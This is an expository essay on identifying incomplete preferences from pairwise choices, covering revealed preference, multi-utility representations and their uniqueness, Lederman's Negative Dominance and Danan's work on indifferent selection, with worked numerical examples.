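# Identifying Incomplete Preferences from Pairwise Choices: Multi-Utility Representations and Their Uniqueness

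## What pairwise choices record and what they leave out

In economics and decision theory, a preference is a ranking of options by how good an agent thinks they are. Choice is the main evidence for it. An observer offers the agent two options at a time, notes which one the agent takes, and builds the ranking from many pairs. Economists call this approach revealed preference and usually trace it to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work. Researchers now apply it to language models as well as to people. The approach can mislead because an agent who has to pick one of two options will pick one, whether or not the agent has any view about which is better.

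Suppose a woman must accept exactly one of two job offers, one with a higher salary and one with a shorter commute, and she accepts the first. This forced choice could reflect any of three states of mind. She may think the first job is better (strict preference). She may think the two are equally good, and have taken the first because she had to take one (indifference). Or she may have found no way to weigh the money against the driving time, so that she judges neither job better and does not judge them equal (incomparability). Mandler's *Economics without Preferences* discusses a similar pair of jobs. The decision may become easy once she works out how little the better-paid job pays per extra hour of driving. But she can reject a very low hourly return and still be unable to say what return would be just enough.

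The formal vocabulary builds on one relation. Weak preference, written x ≽ y, means that the agent takes x to be at least as good as y. The other relations follow from it:

- Strict preference, x ≻ y: x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not.
- Indifference, x ∼ y: both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold.
- Incomparability: neither holds.

A preference is reflexive if every option is at least as good as itself. It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. A relation with both properties is a preorder. A preference is complete if, for every pair of options x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. Completeness rules out incomparability but allows any number of ties.

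An example from the economist David Kreps, which Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice*, take up, shows how a preorder can have gaps. Let x be 4 cans of beer and 11 bottles of wine, y be 3 cans and 10 bottles, and z be 20 cans and 6 bottles. A consumer judges one bundle at least as good as another only when it contains at least as much of both drinks. Then x ≻ y, and z is incomparable to both. The relation is reflexive and transitive, but it leaves two of the three pairs unranked. One cannot redescribe those gaps as ties. If z were exactly as good as x and exactly as good as y, transitivity would make y as good as x, and x has more of everything. (The small-improvement test for incomparability rests on this reasoning.)

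### Choosing and judging

This consumer still chooses one when offered y or z, which is why two relations need to be kept apart. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, defines behavioural preference by what the agent would select if she had to choose, and cognitive preference by which options she likes at least as much as others. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, make nearly the same distinction but call the cognitive relation "mental". Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, make a similar one. Their first relation contains the comparisons that a decision maker could defend to any reasonable person, and it typically has gaps. Their second contains the choices that nobody could convince her were wrong, and they expect it to be complete.

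People's choices don't always reflect their judgments. In one of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, someone receives the files of two job candidates in an alphabetical pile and takes candidate A. An observer infers a preference for A, but the person never read the files and just likes the top of the pile. In a more extreme case, a person consistently chooses whatever makes him least happy. His choices are perfectly orderly, but the ranking an observer would infer from them is the reverse of how happy the options make him. Inferring judgments from choices therefore requires an assumption about how the two are related. The usual assumption, called compatibility, is that an agent who strictly prefers one of two options always chooses it.

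For the behavioural relation, completeness means that one of any two courses of action will turn out to be the preferred one, which Gilboa and colleagues call "almost a truism". They add that the axiom still has some content, because it requires the same choice under the same conditions. Refuting it therefore requires observing different choices under the same conditions.

Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, cite Amos Tversky's 1969 observation that people who repeatedly face the same two options often change their choice, with no learning to explain it. They also describe a study in which the answers depended on how the question was asked. Of 104 subjects who chose directly between two programmes for a polluted beach, 48% took the full clean-up at $750,000 a year over a partial one at $250,000. Another 170 subjects instead stated a value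 that would make two programmes equally good, and the answers of only 12% favoured the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke count such reversals as evidence against completeness. This conclusion depends on their definition of preference, which requires an attraction that stays stable over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes of context. Someone who defines behavioural preference for one fixed way of asking can accept the beach result and still call the relation complete, and Cailloux and Destercke grant that completeness may well be justified under such a restriction.

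The behavioural relation can easily fail to be transitive. The consumer always chooses x over y, but his judgment doesn't rank the other pairs. He may therefore choose y over z one day and z over x another, which makes his choices cyclic. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues require transitivity only of judgment and completeness only of behaviour.

Completeness of the cognitive relation is a much stronger claim, because it requires the agent to have a judgment about every pair, however remote or complicated. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found this idealisation dubious, although their theory of expected utility assumes it. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a parallel theory that drops it. Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought that other axioms also fail to describe real people, but that this one is hard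 to accept even as a norm. Some comparisons concern highly hypothetical situations that the agent will never face, and some are too complex for intuition. Sometimes the agent has only a rough preference. A person might prefer cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the lottery once the odds are reversed, yet be unwilling to name the odds at which she would be indifferent. Aumann doubted that rationality requires her to name them.

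According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory*, many philosophers side with him and hold that rationality constrains the judgments an agent has but does not require a judgment about everything. Most decision theorists add a condition that goes back to Richard Jeffrey: it should be possible to fill the gaps without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality. The drinks example meets this condition, because the consumer could place z above both other bundles, level with x, between x and y, level with y, or below both, and each of these five completions is transitive.

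### The objection that not choosing is a choice

If the woman with the two offers turns both down, she has chosen unemployment, a third option with its own consequences, which an observer can rank against the jobs. On this view, an agent cannot avoid choosing, so "incomparable" never describes what she does, and only the behavioural relation has content.

Gilboa and colleagues allow for incompleteness but take the worry seriously, because someone eventually makes a decision, and a theory that leaves it out may be well reasoned but irrelevant. Their example of the redescription is a statistician who can reject neither a hypothesis nor its negation. She seems to have no ranking of the two, but we can equally credit her with a complete preference over three acts: asserting the hypothesis, asserting its negation, and keeping silent.

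The objection is right about a single choice. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that a person with complete preferences could have made any choice from a pair that an undecided person makes. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, states that one-shot choices provide no behavioural way to distinguish indifference from incompleteness.

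The claim that incomparability has no behavioural meaning is true of isolated choices but too strong for behaviour in general. Mandler shows that an agent who makes a series of trades only among options she is indifferent between never ends up worse off, whereas a series of trades between incomparable options can leave her with less than she started with. In the drinks example, the consumer swaps x for z, which he does not judge worse, and then swaps z for y, which he does not judge worse than z. He ends up with one can and one bottle fewer than he had at the start. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore has a reason to be careful that an indifferent agent lacks, and Mandler's book suggests that the most obvious way to be careful is to stick to the status quo.

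Someone who only wants to predict the next choice can perhaps ignore whether it reflects strict preference, indifference or incomparability, but a planner choosing for other people can't. Danan (2006) imagines a planner who must pick one of two social alternatives, a or b, that affect two people. The first strictly prefers a and chooses it, while the second is indifferent and happens to choose b. Moving from b to a would benefit the first person without making the second worse off, but a planner who treats every choice as a strict preference sees a conflict and may leave b in place. Now suppose the second person finds a and b incomparable but still chooses b. She no longer judges a at least as good as b, so a is no longer an improvement that everyone can accept, even though both people's choices are the same as before.

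### What the observer gets to see

How much of this an observer can recover depends on how the choices are recorded. The least detailed record lists only the one option selected from each pair. A choice function is a rule that selects a single option from every menu, and a forced-choice task yields a choice function restricted to menus of two.

A richer record, called a choice correspondence, lists every option that the agent would accept. It is harder to interpret because the agent ends up taking only one of them. Rubinstein and Salant read the listed options as those the agent would choose under some further circumstance that the model leaves out, such as the order of presentation. An experimenter can also let people mark more than one option, as in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021). If a subject truthfully marks both options of a pair, this rules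 out strict preference but leaves both indifference and incomparability possible. Danan (2006) observes that an indifferent agent has no particular reason to use a randomising device that the experimenter provides, because she sees no harm in picking an option herself. She likewise has no particular reason to mark both options, so a single mark does not rule out indifference.

The third kind of record is how often the agent takes each option over many repetitions. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues count x as strictly preferred in behaviour if the agent takes it every time, and as weakly preferred if the agent takes it at least sometimes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to the answer labels. If the model is indifferent between A and B, and has no bias towards whichever comes first, it should assign each label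 a probability of one half.

A 70–30 split means different things under these two readings. On the first, both options are choosable and the agent is behaviourally indifferent. On the second, which treats choice as based on utility plus a random disturbance, the option chosen 70% of the time has the higher utility. No particular choice frequency identifies incomparability under either reading. An agent with no judgment about a pair might toss a coin and produce an even split, or always take the first option on the list and produce a perfectly consistent record.

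### What it means to identify a preference

Data identify a preference when only one preference fits both the data and the observer's assumptions. Suppose the observer sees a forced choice of x over y, of x over z, and of z over y, this time without knowing what the options are. If the agent's judgment is a preorder and she always chooses the strictly preferred option when there is one, 13 of the 29 preorders on three options fit. One of these ties all three options, and another leaves every pair incomparable. Certain strict rankings are absent from all 13 (y is never strictly better than x, for instance), but no ranking of one option over another is common to all of them.

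If we also assume completeness, four preorders remain, and all four contain x ≽ z and z ≽ y. If we exclude ties too, only x ≻ z ≻ y remains. All of the narrowing since the first step comes from the assumptions, because the observer has learned nothing new about the agent.

Data can also identify part of a preference. In *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026), a ranking of one option over another is identified if every admissible preference that extends the data contains it. The admissible preferences are the convex ones, under which a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. To test whether x must be at least as good as y, the paper follows a 1982 method of Hal Varian's, adding y ≻ x to the data and checking for a contradiction. A contradiction shows that y is not strictly better than x. Concluding that x ≽ y also requires completeness, because without it the two options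 might be incomparable.

A single utility function cannot represent an incomplete preference, because any two numbers can be compared, but a set of functions can. In such a representation, x ≽ y holds exactly when every function in the set assigns x at least as high a value as y. For the drinks, two functions suffice, one counting cans and the other counting bottles. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok establish a representation of this kind for preferences over lotteries.

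## Representing incomplete preferences by a set of utilities, and how far the set is unique

A single utility function can still respect every comparison that the agent does make. For lotteries, which assign probabilities to prizes, Aumann looked for a function u on prizes whose expected value is higher for lottery P than for lottery Q whenever the agent strictly prefers P to Q, and equal whenever she is indifferent between them. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, calls such a function an Aumann utility and explains that if a lottery has the highest expected u in a set, the agent strictly prefers nothing else in that set to it. Maximising expected u is therefore enough to find one acceptable choice for her.

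The condition runs only from preferences to numbers, so a higher number need not mean a strict preference. The consumer of beer and wine had bundles x (4 cans and 11 bottles), y (3 and 10) and z (20 and 6), and his only strict ranking was x ≻ y. Adding up cans and bottles gives x a value of 15, y 13 and z 26, which respects x ≻ y but puts z on top. Counting each bottle as ten cans gives 114, 103 and 80, which also respects x ≻ y but puts z at the bottom. Neither function shows that the consumer has no view about z. *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (2024) states more generally that one cannot usually recover a preorder from a single function of this kind.

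### Every preorder has a set of utilities

A set of utility functions can distinguish indifference from incomparability. In a multi-utility representation, s ≽ t exactly when every function gives s at least as high a value as t. The agent strictly prefers s to t if, in addition, at least one function gives s a higher value. She is indifferent if every function gives the two options the same value. The options are incomparable if one function gives s a higher value and another gives t a higher value.

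Evren and Ok (2011) show in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* that every preorder can be represented by a set of utilities. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) traces the short construction to earlier work by Efe Ok. The construction assigns each option r a function f_r that equals 1 on every option weakly preferred to r and 0 on every other option.

Suppose first that s ≽ t. If f_r(t) = 1, then t ≽ r, so s ≽ r by transitivity and f_r(s) = 1. Hence f_r(s) ≥ f_r(t) for every r. Conversely, suppose that f_r(s) ≥ f_r(t) for every r. Since t ≽ t by reflexivity, f_t(t) = 1. Then f_t(s) = 1 as well, so s ≽ t.

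The proof uses only reflexivity and transitivity. Any preference that a set of utilities represents must have both properties, because "at least as much" is reflexive and transitive for numbers. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, therefore treat the restriction to preorders as the main limit of the approach.

For the drinks, the construction gives three functions, which look nothing like counts of cans and bottles. Both sets represent the same preference:

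| Function | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f_y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f_z | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cans | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| Bottles | 11 | 10 | 6 |

The functions f_r only encode the list of comparisons as numbers, so the existence of a representation is no evidence that the agent has several criteria in mind.

The construction also covers complete preferences that no single utility function can represent. Suppose someone ranks wines by strength, measured as a real number, and prefers red to white only when two wines are equally strong. A single utility function would need a gap between the values of white and red at every strength. These gaps could not overlap, so each would contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are fewer rational numbers than real numbers. The set of all the functions f_r does represent this preference.

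### Continuous sets and finite sets

The functions f_r jump from 0 to 1, so one more drop of wine can change a bundle's value abruptly. For practical work, economists prefer a small number of continuous functions. In *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, Ok (2002) gives continuous and semicontinuous representations for preferences that are "not too incomplete" in a sense he specifies. (A semicontinuous function may jump, but only in one direction.) These representations use a vector-valued utility, which assigns each option a list of numbers instead of one. Evren and Ok later found that requiring continuity alone restricts preferences surprisingly little, and that the restrictive requirement is having only finitely many functions.

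The number of functions needed depends on which pairs of options the preference leaves unranked. *A new approach on distributed systems* (2023) equates this number with the dimension of the order, if the order has no ties and every function must give a strictly preferred option a higher value. The dimension is the smallest number of complete rankings such that one option beats another in the order exactly when it does so in every ranking. The order on the drinks has dimension two, with z at the top of one ranking and at the bottom of the other.

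It is tempting to measure "not too incomplete" by how many options can be mutually incomparable. *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities* (2024) attributes a theorem of this form to Evren and Ok: a semicontinuous preorder has a finite semicontinuous representation if every set of mutually incomparable options is finite. In that wording the condition is too weak. Take n pairs of options, a₁ and b₁ up to aₙ and bₙ. Each b is better than every a except its own partner, and there are no other rankings. For each pair, some function must give a more than its partner b. But no function can do this for two pairs i and j, because it would then have to satisfy

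aᵢ > bᵢ ≥ aⱼ > bⱼ ≥ aᵢ.

So n pairs need at least n functions. Consider an ordering made of a group of two pairs, then a group of three, then four and so on, with everything in a later group better than everything in an earlier one. Any set of mutually incomparable options lies inside one group and is finite, but no finite number of functions represents the whole ordering. We can treat the options as isolated points, so continuity imposes no restriction. Bosi and colleagues define the condition by a single bound on the size of all such sets, which excludes this example.

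Finiteness and continuity together also restrict the individual functions. Suppose finitely many continuous functions represent an incomplete preference over a connected space of options, such as all possible quantities of beer and wine. If the agent strictly prefers at least one option to another, then some function must give equal values to two options that the agent strictly ranks. Counting cans of beer is such a function, since it ignores an extra bottle of wine. If instead every function gave a higher value to every strictly preferred option, the options strictly better than a given one would form an open set, because that set would be the intersection of finitely many open sets. The options at least as good would form a closed set. A 1971 lemma of David Schmeidler's implies that the preference would then be complete, contradicting the assumption. Bosi and colleagues use the same argument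 for a more general kind of representation.

### Lotteries and the cone argument

Utilities carry more information once the options are lotteries. The theorem of Dubra and colleagues covers lotteries over any compact metric space of prizes, which includes every finite list. It keeps the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apart from completeness:

- Preorder: ≽ is reflexive and transitive.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes how they compare. Formally, P ≽ Q if and only if αP + (1−α)R ≽ αQ + (1−α)R, for any lottery R and any α above 0 and at most 1.
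- Continuity: if Pₙ ≽ Qₙ for every n, and the two sequences converge to P and Q, then P ≽ Q.

Under these axioms there is a set U of continuous functions on prizes such that P ≽ Q exactly when every u in U has an expected value at least as high under P as under Q. This is called an expected multi-utility representation. If the preferences are also complete and the agent is not indifferent between everything, one function is enough and the theorem becomes von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

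The proof is easiest to follow with a finite number n of prizes. A lottery is then a list of n probabilities, and P − Q is a list of n numbers that add up to zero. This difference describes a shift of probability from some prizes to others. Let C be the set of all nonnegative multiples of differences P − Q for which P ≽ Q.

1. *Only the difference matters.* Suppose P′ ≽ Q′ and P − Q = λ(P′ − Q′) for some λ > 0. Then P + λQ′ = Q + λP′. By independence, one part Q with λ parts P′ is at least as good as one part Q with λ parts Q′. By the equation, the first of these mixtures is also one part P with λ parts Q′. Both mixtures now contain λ parts Q′, and independence allows us to cancel them, which leaves P ≽ Q.
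2. *C is a convex cone.* If P ≽ Q and P′ ≽ Q′, then an even mixture of P and P′ is at least as good as one of Q and P′, which is at least as good as one of Q and Q′. Unequal weights work the same way, so the sum of two members of C is again in C.
3. *C is closed.* This follows from continuity. Any small shift of probability can start from the lottery that gives all prizes equal chances, so a convergent sequence of favourable shifts becomes a convergent sequence of lotteries, each at least as good as that one.
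4. *Separation.* If P is not at least as good as Q, then P − Q lies outside C. A hyperplane through the origin separates a point from a closed convex cone that does not contain it. So there is a list u of n numbers whose product with every member of C is nonnegative and whose product with P − Q is negative.

The list u has one number for each prize, so it is a utility function, and its product with P − Q is the difference in expected utility. Taking U to be all the functions that are nonnegative on C completes the proof. Under each of these functions, no shift in probability that the agent welcomes lowers expected utility.

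Evren observes that U may have to be infinite even with finitely many prizes. With four prizes, C lies in a three-dimensional space and can be a round cone, which finitely many linear inequalities cannot describe.

### How far the set is unique

Dubra and colleagues also prove that two sets of utilities represent the same preference over lotteries exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone. The cone generated by a set consists of all sums of nonnegative multiples of its members plus arbitrary constants, together with all limits of these sums.

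One direction of the proof is easy. If every function in U gives P at least as high an expected value as Q, then so does every nonnegative combination of these functions and every limit of such combinations. Adding a constant preserves the comparison because it changes both expected values by the same amount.

For the other half, suppose that V contains a function w outside the cone that U generates. Separation then gives a list d of numbers, one per prize, whose product with every function in the cone is nonnegative and whose product with w is negative. The cone contains constants of both signs, so the entries of d sum to zero, which makes d a multiple of a difference P − Q between two lotteries. Therefore P ≽ Q holds in the preference that U represents but not in the one that V represents.

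If U contains a single non-constant function u, its cone consists of the functions αu + β with α ≥ 0. The result then reduces to the familiar fact that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

Nothing comparable holds when the observer has only the ranking of the options and no lotteries. The set then still represents the same preferences after a different increasing function is applied to each of its members, such as squaring the number of cans and taking the logarithm of the number of bottles. *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (2021) describes another way to produce new sets. It starts with any representing set and any one function u that gives more to every strictly preferred option, and replaces each v in the set with all the functions v + αu with α > 0. Adding αu preserves every ranking that the agent has. If v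 was needed to rule out a ranking she lacks, v + αu still rules it out when α is small enough.

The two sets in the table represent the same preorder on the three bundles but generate different cones. The function f_y gives x and y the same value and z less. No nonnegative combination of cans and bottles does that, since x has more of both than y. As a result, the two sets can rank lotteries over the bundles differently. A lottery with a 90% chance of x and a 10% chance of z yields 5.6 cans and 10.5 bottles on average, so it beats y if the utilities are the two counts. If the utilities are the three indicator functions, the lottery and y are incomparable, because f_y gives the lottery 0.9 and y 1, while f_x gives the lottery 0.9 and y 0. An observer who knows only how the consumer ranks the bundles themselves has no basis for choosing between the two sets.

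The ordinal ranking does fix the largest representing set, which contains every function that never gives a weakly preferred option a lower value than the alternative. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, obtains this set by a version of the cone argument that needs no lotteries. He treats an exchange of one option for another as a formal difference, collects the favourable exchanges in a cone, and takes all the linear functions that are nonnegative on it. With finitely many options, a finite list of linear inequalities describes the result. For the drinks, the only inequality is that x gets at least as much as y, so the value of z is unrestricted.

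### An example with three prizes

Let the prizes be a, b and c, and let U contain two functions, u₁ = (1, 0.2, 0) and u₂ = (1, 0.8, 0), where the entries are the values of a, b and c. Both functions rank a above b and b above c, so an observer who offers only sure prizes would see a complete preference.

A lottery that gives a with probability p and c otherwise has expected utility p under both functions, while b has utility 0.2 under u₁ and 0.8 under u₂. So b is better if p is 0.2 or less, and the lottery is better if p is 0.8 or more. If p is strictly between 0.2 and 0.8, the lottery has higher expected utility than b under u₁ but lower under u₂, so the two are incomparable.

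The two numbers also determine every other comparison. Suppose a shift changes the probability of a by Δa and that of b by Δb, with the probability of c changing to keep the total at one. The agent weakly prefers the new lottery exactly when Δa + 0.2Δb ≥ 0 and Δa + 0.8Δb ≥ 0, and these two inequalities define the cone C. For example, she will give up ten percentage points of b only if she gets at least eight more points of a, and she will give up at most two points of a to gain ten points of b.

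Adding a third function, (1, 0.5, 0), does not change the preference represented. This function is the average of u₁ and u₂, so whenever both give one lottery at least as much expected utility as another, it does too. Any or all of the functions (1, t, 0) with t between 0.2 and 0.8 can be added in the same way, so the size of the set is not identified. The smallest number of functions needed to represent the preference is identified, and here it is two.

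The preference does not identify weights on the functions either. Averaging u₁ and u₂ equally, as if they were two equally influential sides of the agent's character, puts b at 0.5. But (100, 20, 0) represents the same attitudes as u₁, and averaging it with u₂ gives (50.5, 10.4, 0), which puts b at about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the choice is between b and a 40% chance of a, b has the higher value under the first average and the lottery has the higher value under the second. Both averages come from sets that represent the same preference, so the preference gives no reason to favour either. A theory of how the agent picks between incomparable options would have to base the weights on something other than the preference.

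At the endpoint p = 0.2, the agent strictly prefers b to the lottery because u₂ gives b a higher value, but u₁ gives them the same value, so someone who maximised u₁ alone might give her the lottery. Evren regards such functions as a practical weakness of the representation and proposes another, in which every function respects strict preferences as well as indifference. This alternative requires the set of lotteries strictly better than a given one to be open, which rules out the strict preference for b at exactly p = 0.2. In Evren's framework, a preference can also satisfy the continuity axiom above only if it has no strict rankings or no incomparable pairs. The disagreement matters little to an experimenter in this example, because it concerns exact boundary probabilities.

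A larger difference arises between two rules for predicting choice from a menu of three. Under the first, the agent may choose any option that no other option beats. Under the second, she adopts one of her utilities and maximises it. Suppose the menu contains b, an even chance of a or c, and a lottery Z that gives a with probability 0.25, b with 0.45 and c with 0.30. Under a function (1, t, 0) these are worth t, 0.5 and 0.25 + 0.45t. Z is better than b when t is 0.2, and better than the even chance when t is 0.8, so the agent strictly prefers neither alternative to Z. The first rule therefore allows her to choose Z. The second does not, because Z is not the best of the three for any t between 0.2 and 0.8. Evren shows that under his representation the two rules agree whenever the menu also contains all mixtures of its members. In this example, an even mixture of the first two options beats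 Z. The rules also agree on menus of two, because each of two incomparable options is the better one under some function in the set, so pairwise choices cannot distinguish the rules.

### Comparing degrees of incompleteness

Suppose one agent makes fewer comparisons than another, in the sense that P ≽ Q for the first always implies P ≽ Q for the second. Then the first agent's cone C of favourable shifts lies inside the second's. A utility must be nonnegative on every shift in an agent's C, so the agent with less complete preferences has a larger cone of utilities.

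In the example, suppose a second agent has utilities (1, 0.3, 0) and (1, 0.6, 0). She can rank b against a lottery that gives a with probability p and c otherwise whenever p is at most 0.3 or at least 0.6. Her range of indecision lies inside the original agent's range of 0.2 to 0.8, and her cone of utilities lies inside the original agent's cone. A third agent, with utilities (1, 0.7, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0), has a still narrower range, but it extends beyond the original agent's. At p = 0.85 she is undecided, while the original agent prefers the lottery. Since neither range contains the other, neither agent's cone contains the other's.

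Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give definitions for both situations. For a lottery over sums of money, they consider the sure amounts that the agent neither strictly prefers to the lottery nor ranks strictly below it. These amounts form an interval. One preference has greater taste incompleteness at that lottery if its interval contains the other's. If neither interval contains the other, the two can be ranked by length. This allows any two agents to be compared but gives less information about where each will hesitate.

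When the lottery's variance is small, the length of the interval is approximately half the variance times the difference between the highest and lowest Arrow–Pratt coefficients of risk aversion (−u″/u′, evaluated at the lottery's mean) in the set of utilities. For example, an even chance of $90 or $110 has a variance of 100. If the coefficients run from 0.01 to 0.03, the interval is about one dollar long, and the agent is undecided between the lottery and any sure amount from roughly $98.50 to $99.50.

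Karni and Vierø also represent beliefs by a set of probability distributions, alongside the set of utilities, and derive consequences for investors. Suppose an investor thinks the probability of the first of two states is between 0.4 and 0.6, and she holds equal amounts of two securities, each of which pays a dollar in a different state. She keeps this portfolio as long as the price of the first state's security relative to the other is between 0.4/0.6 (about 0.67) and 0.6/0.4 (1.5). If her range of probabilities were wider, she would keep it over a wider range of prices.

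These intervals still contain less information than the cone. With a fourth prize d added to the example, two agents can have the same intervals but different preferences. The first agent's utilities for (a, b, d, c) are (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0) and (1, 0.8, 0.8, 0). The second agent has these two and also has (1, 0.2, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0). For both agents, comparing either b or d with lotteries over a and c gives an interval from 0.2 to 0.8. But the first agent is indifferent between b and d, while the second finds them incomparable.

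Karni and Vierø make the corresponding point about beliefs with a three-state example from Amarante and Maccheroni. One set of beliefs consists of all mixtures of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). A larger set contains every belief that gives the first state a probability from 1/2 to 2/3 and the third a probability from 0 to 1/6. Every event has the same range of probabilities under both sets. But an act worth 2, 1 and 0 in the three states has an expected value of exactly 1.5 under every belief in the first set, and of anywhere from 4/3 to 5/3 under those in the second. To recover the cone, an observer needs more than comparisons of single prizes or bets with a standard yardstick.

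### Negative Dominance and the independence axiom

The cone argument uses independence at almost every step. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) argues that this axiom is much more questionable when preferences are incomplete. His example is a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. One trade would gain her four apples and lose her two oranges, and another would gain her four oranges and lose her two apples. She does not rank either trade against keeping what she has. She is then offered a lottery that gives her one trade or the other with equal probability.

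On average the lottery brings one more apple and one more orange. If the set of utilities consists of the count of apples and the count of oranges, both rise by 1, so she strictly prefers the lottery to her present holdings. Yet she will end up with one of the two outcomes, and she prefers neither of them to what she has. Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance rules this pattern out: if someone strictly prefers one lottery to another, then she must strictly prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. For complete preferences this is an uncontroversial dominance principle. (The three-prize example never violates it, because the agent there ranks all the sure prizes.)

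Lederman's main result assumes that she values a lottery at its average only when the quantity of one fruit is fixed, so the conflict does not depend on assuming this for lotteries over mixed bundles. The pair (apples, oranges) gives the changes in her holdings. An even chance of (−4, 0) or (4, 0) is as good as (0, 0), and so is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4). By independence, a lottery with all four outcomes equally likely is also as good as (0, 0). Replacing (−4, 0) with (−4, 4) and (0, −4) with (4, −4) adds four pieces of fruit to each of those outcomes and takes nothing away, so by independence the new lottery is strictly better than (0, 0). Its outcomes can be grouped into two pairs: an even chance of (0, 4) or (−4, 4) is as good as (−2, 4), and an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2). By independence again, an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2) is strictly better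 than (0, 0), which Negative Dominance forbids.

The argument works even if she finds only a few exchanges of one fruit for the other incomparable to the status quo, provided that these go in both directions and that she prefers the improved average between them to the status quo. One could object that the incomparable bundles form a convex set, but Lederman finds this implausible for a consumer who treats the two fruits alike.

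A defender of expected multi-utility can reject Negative Dominance on principled grounds. Suppose she settled on an exchange rate, with weight w on apples and 1 − w on oranges. The first outcome would then be worth 6w − 2 and the second 4 − 6w. The first is a gain whenever w exceeds 1/3, and the second whenever w is below 2/3. So at every exchange rate at least one outcome is a gain, and the average is always +1. Negative Dominance requires one particular outcome to be a gain at every rate. Someone who thinks that having incomplete preferences is a matter of not having settled the rate has little reason to accept that requirement. Lederman's intuition has more force if the gaps are permanent and there is no underlying rate to settle, because she then ends up with something she does not prefer, whichever way the lottery turns out.

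Lederman identifies a second reply, that a set of utilities can satisfy Negative Dominance if it is large enough. Such a set could contain every function that never decreases when she gets more fruit, including those that jump from 0 to 1. Some of these functions give her present holdings 1 and both outcomes of the lottery 0, while others give her holdings 0 and both outcomes 1, so the lottery and the status quo become incomparable. But an even chance of losing one apple or gaining a hundred is then also incomparable to the status quo, because one of the functions drops to 0 as soon as she loses an apple. An agent who values gambles on apples alone by the average number of apples they yield cannot have this set, and Lederman thinks a rational agent may well be like that. The second reply therefore saves the representation only for agents who make very few comparisons under risk, and the first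 reply seems better.

Lederman prefers to weaken independence. He proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with a theory on which a lottery is worth its average when all its possible outcomes are comparable with one another, and stochastically dominant lotteries are always preferred. But with independence weakened, whether P ≽ Q no longer depends only on the difference P − Q, so the first step of the cone argument fails. He reports that he could not find a simple utility function, or set of functions, to represent such preferences, so an observer who adopts his theory does not yet have a set of utilities to identify.

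## Inferring tastes from forced choices

A set of utilities describes an agent's judgments, but an observer usually sees only her choices. In *Revealed preference and indifferent selection* (working paper 2006, published 2008), Danan works out when her choices are enough to identify her judgments. He assumes the observer knows, without error, which option she would choose from every possible pair. Here ≽ refers to her judgments and "chooses" to her behaviour.

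### Where choice and judgment can differ

Danan links the two relations only by compatibility, which means that if a ≻ b, then she chooses a over b. He accepts that addiction, for example, may violate this condition, but thinks the condition is natural in most economic settings. Compatibility does not restrict what she chooses when she is indifferent.

Danan also assumes that the chooser's judgments are complete. Suppose she chooses a over b. She cannot think b strictly better, because then she would have chosen b. Completeness leaves only a ≻ b and a ∼ b, so a ≽ b. Every choice therefore reveals a weak preference, and the observer's only mistake can be to read a tie as a strict preference. Danan calls a pick between two equally good options an indifferent selection. The argument doesn't require choices or judgments to be transitive.

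Ties alone can still leave a lot open. In Danan's example, the options are bundles (x₁, x₂) of two goods. The agent chooses the bundle with the larger total x₁ + x₂, and if the totals are equal she chooses the one with more of good 1. So she chooses (3, 0) over (0, 2), and (2, 0) over (0, 2). Danan gives three complete preferences that are compatible with all her choices:

- She judges exactly as she chooses, and thinks (2, 0) strictly better than (0, 2).
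- She cares only about the total, and uses good 1 to break ties.
- She is indifferent between all bundles, and her way of choosing reflects no taste at all.

Further choices cannot settle the matter, because the record already covers every pair. The observer has to assume something more about her judgments.

### Savage's bonus

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage suggested a way to detect indifference. Suppose someone chooses a concert ticket over a book, and the observer then adds a little money to the book. If she was indifferent, any bonus, however small, should make her switch. If she strictly preferred the ticket, some bonuses will be too small to change her mind.

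Danan makes this precise by treating each option as a basic alternative with a sum of money attached, and assuming that the agent always wants more money. With a further continuity assumption, a ≽ b holds exactly when she chooses a over b whenever a carries a bonus, however small. Another attribute, such as the quality of a good or how early it arrives, could replace money if it varies as finely and she always wants more of it.

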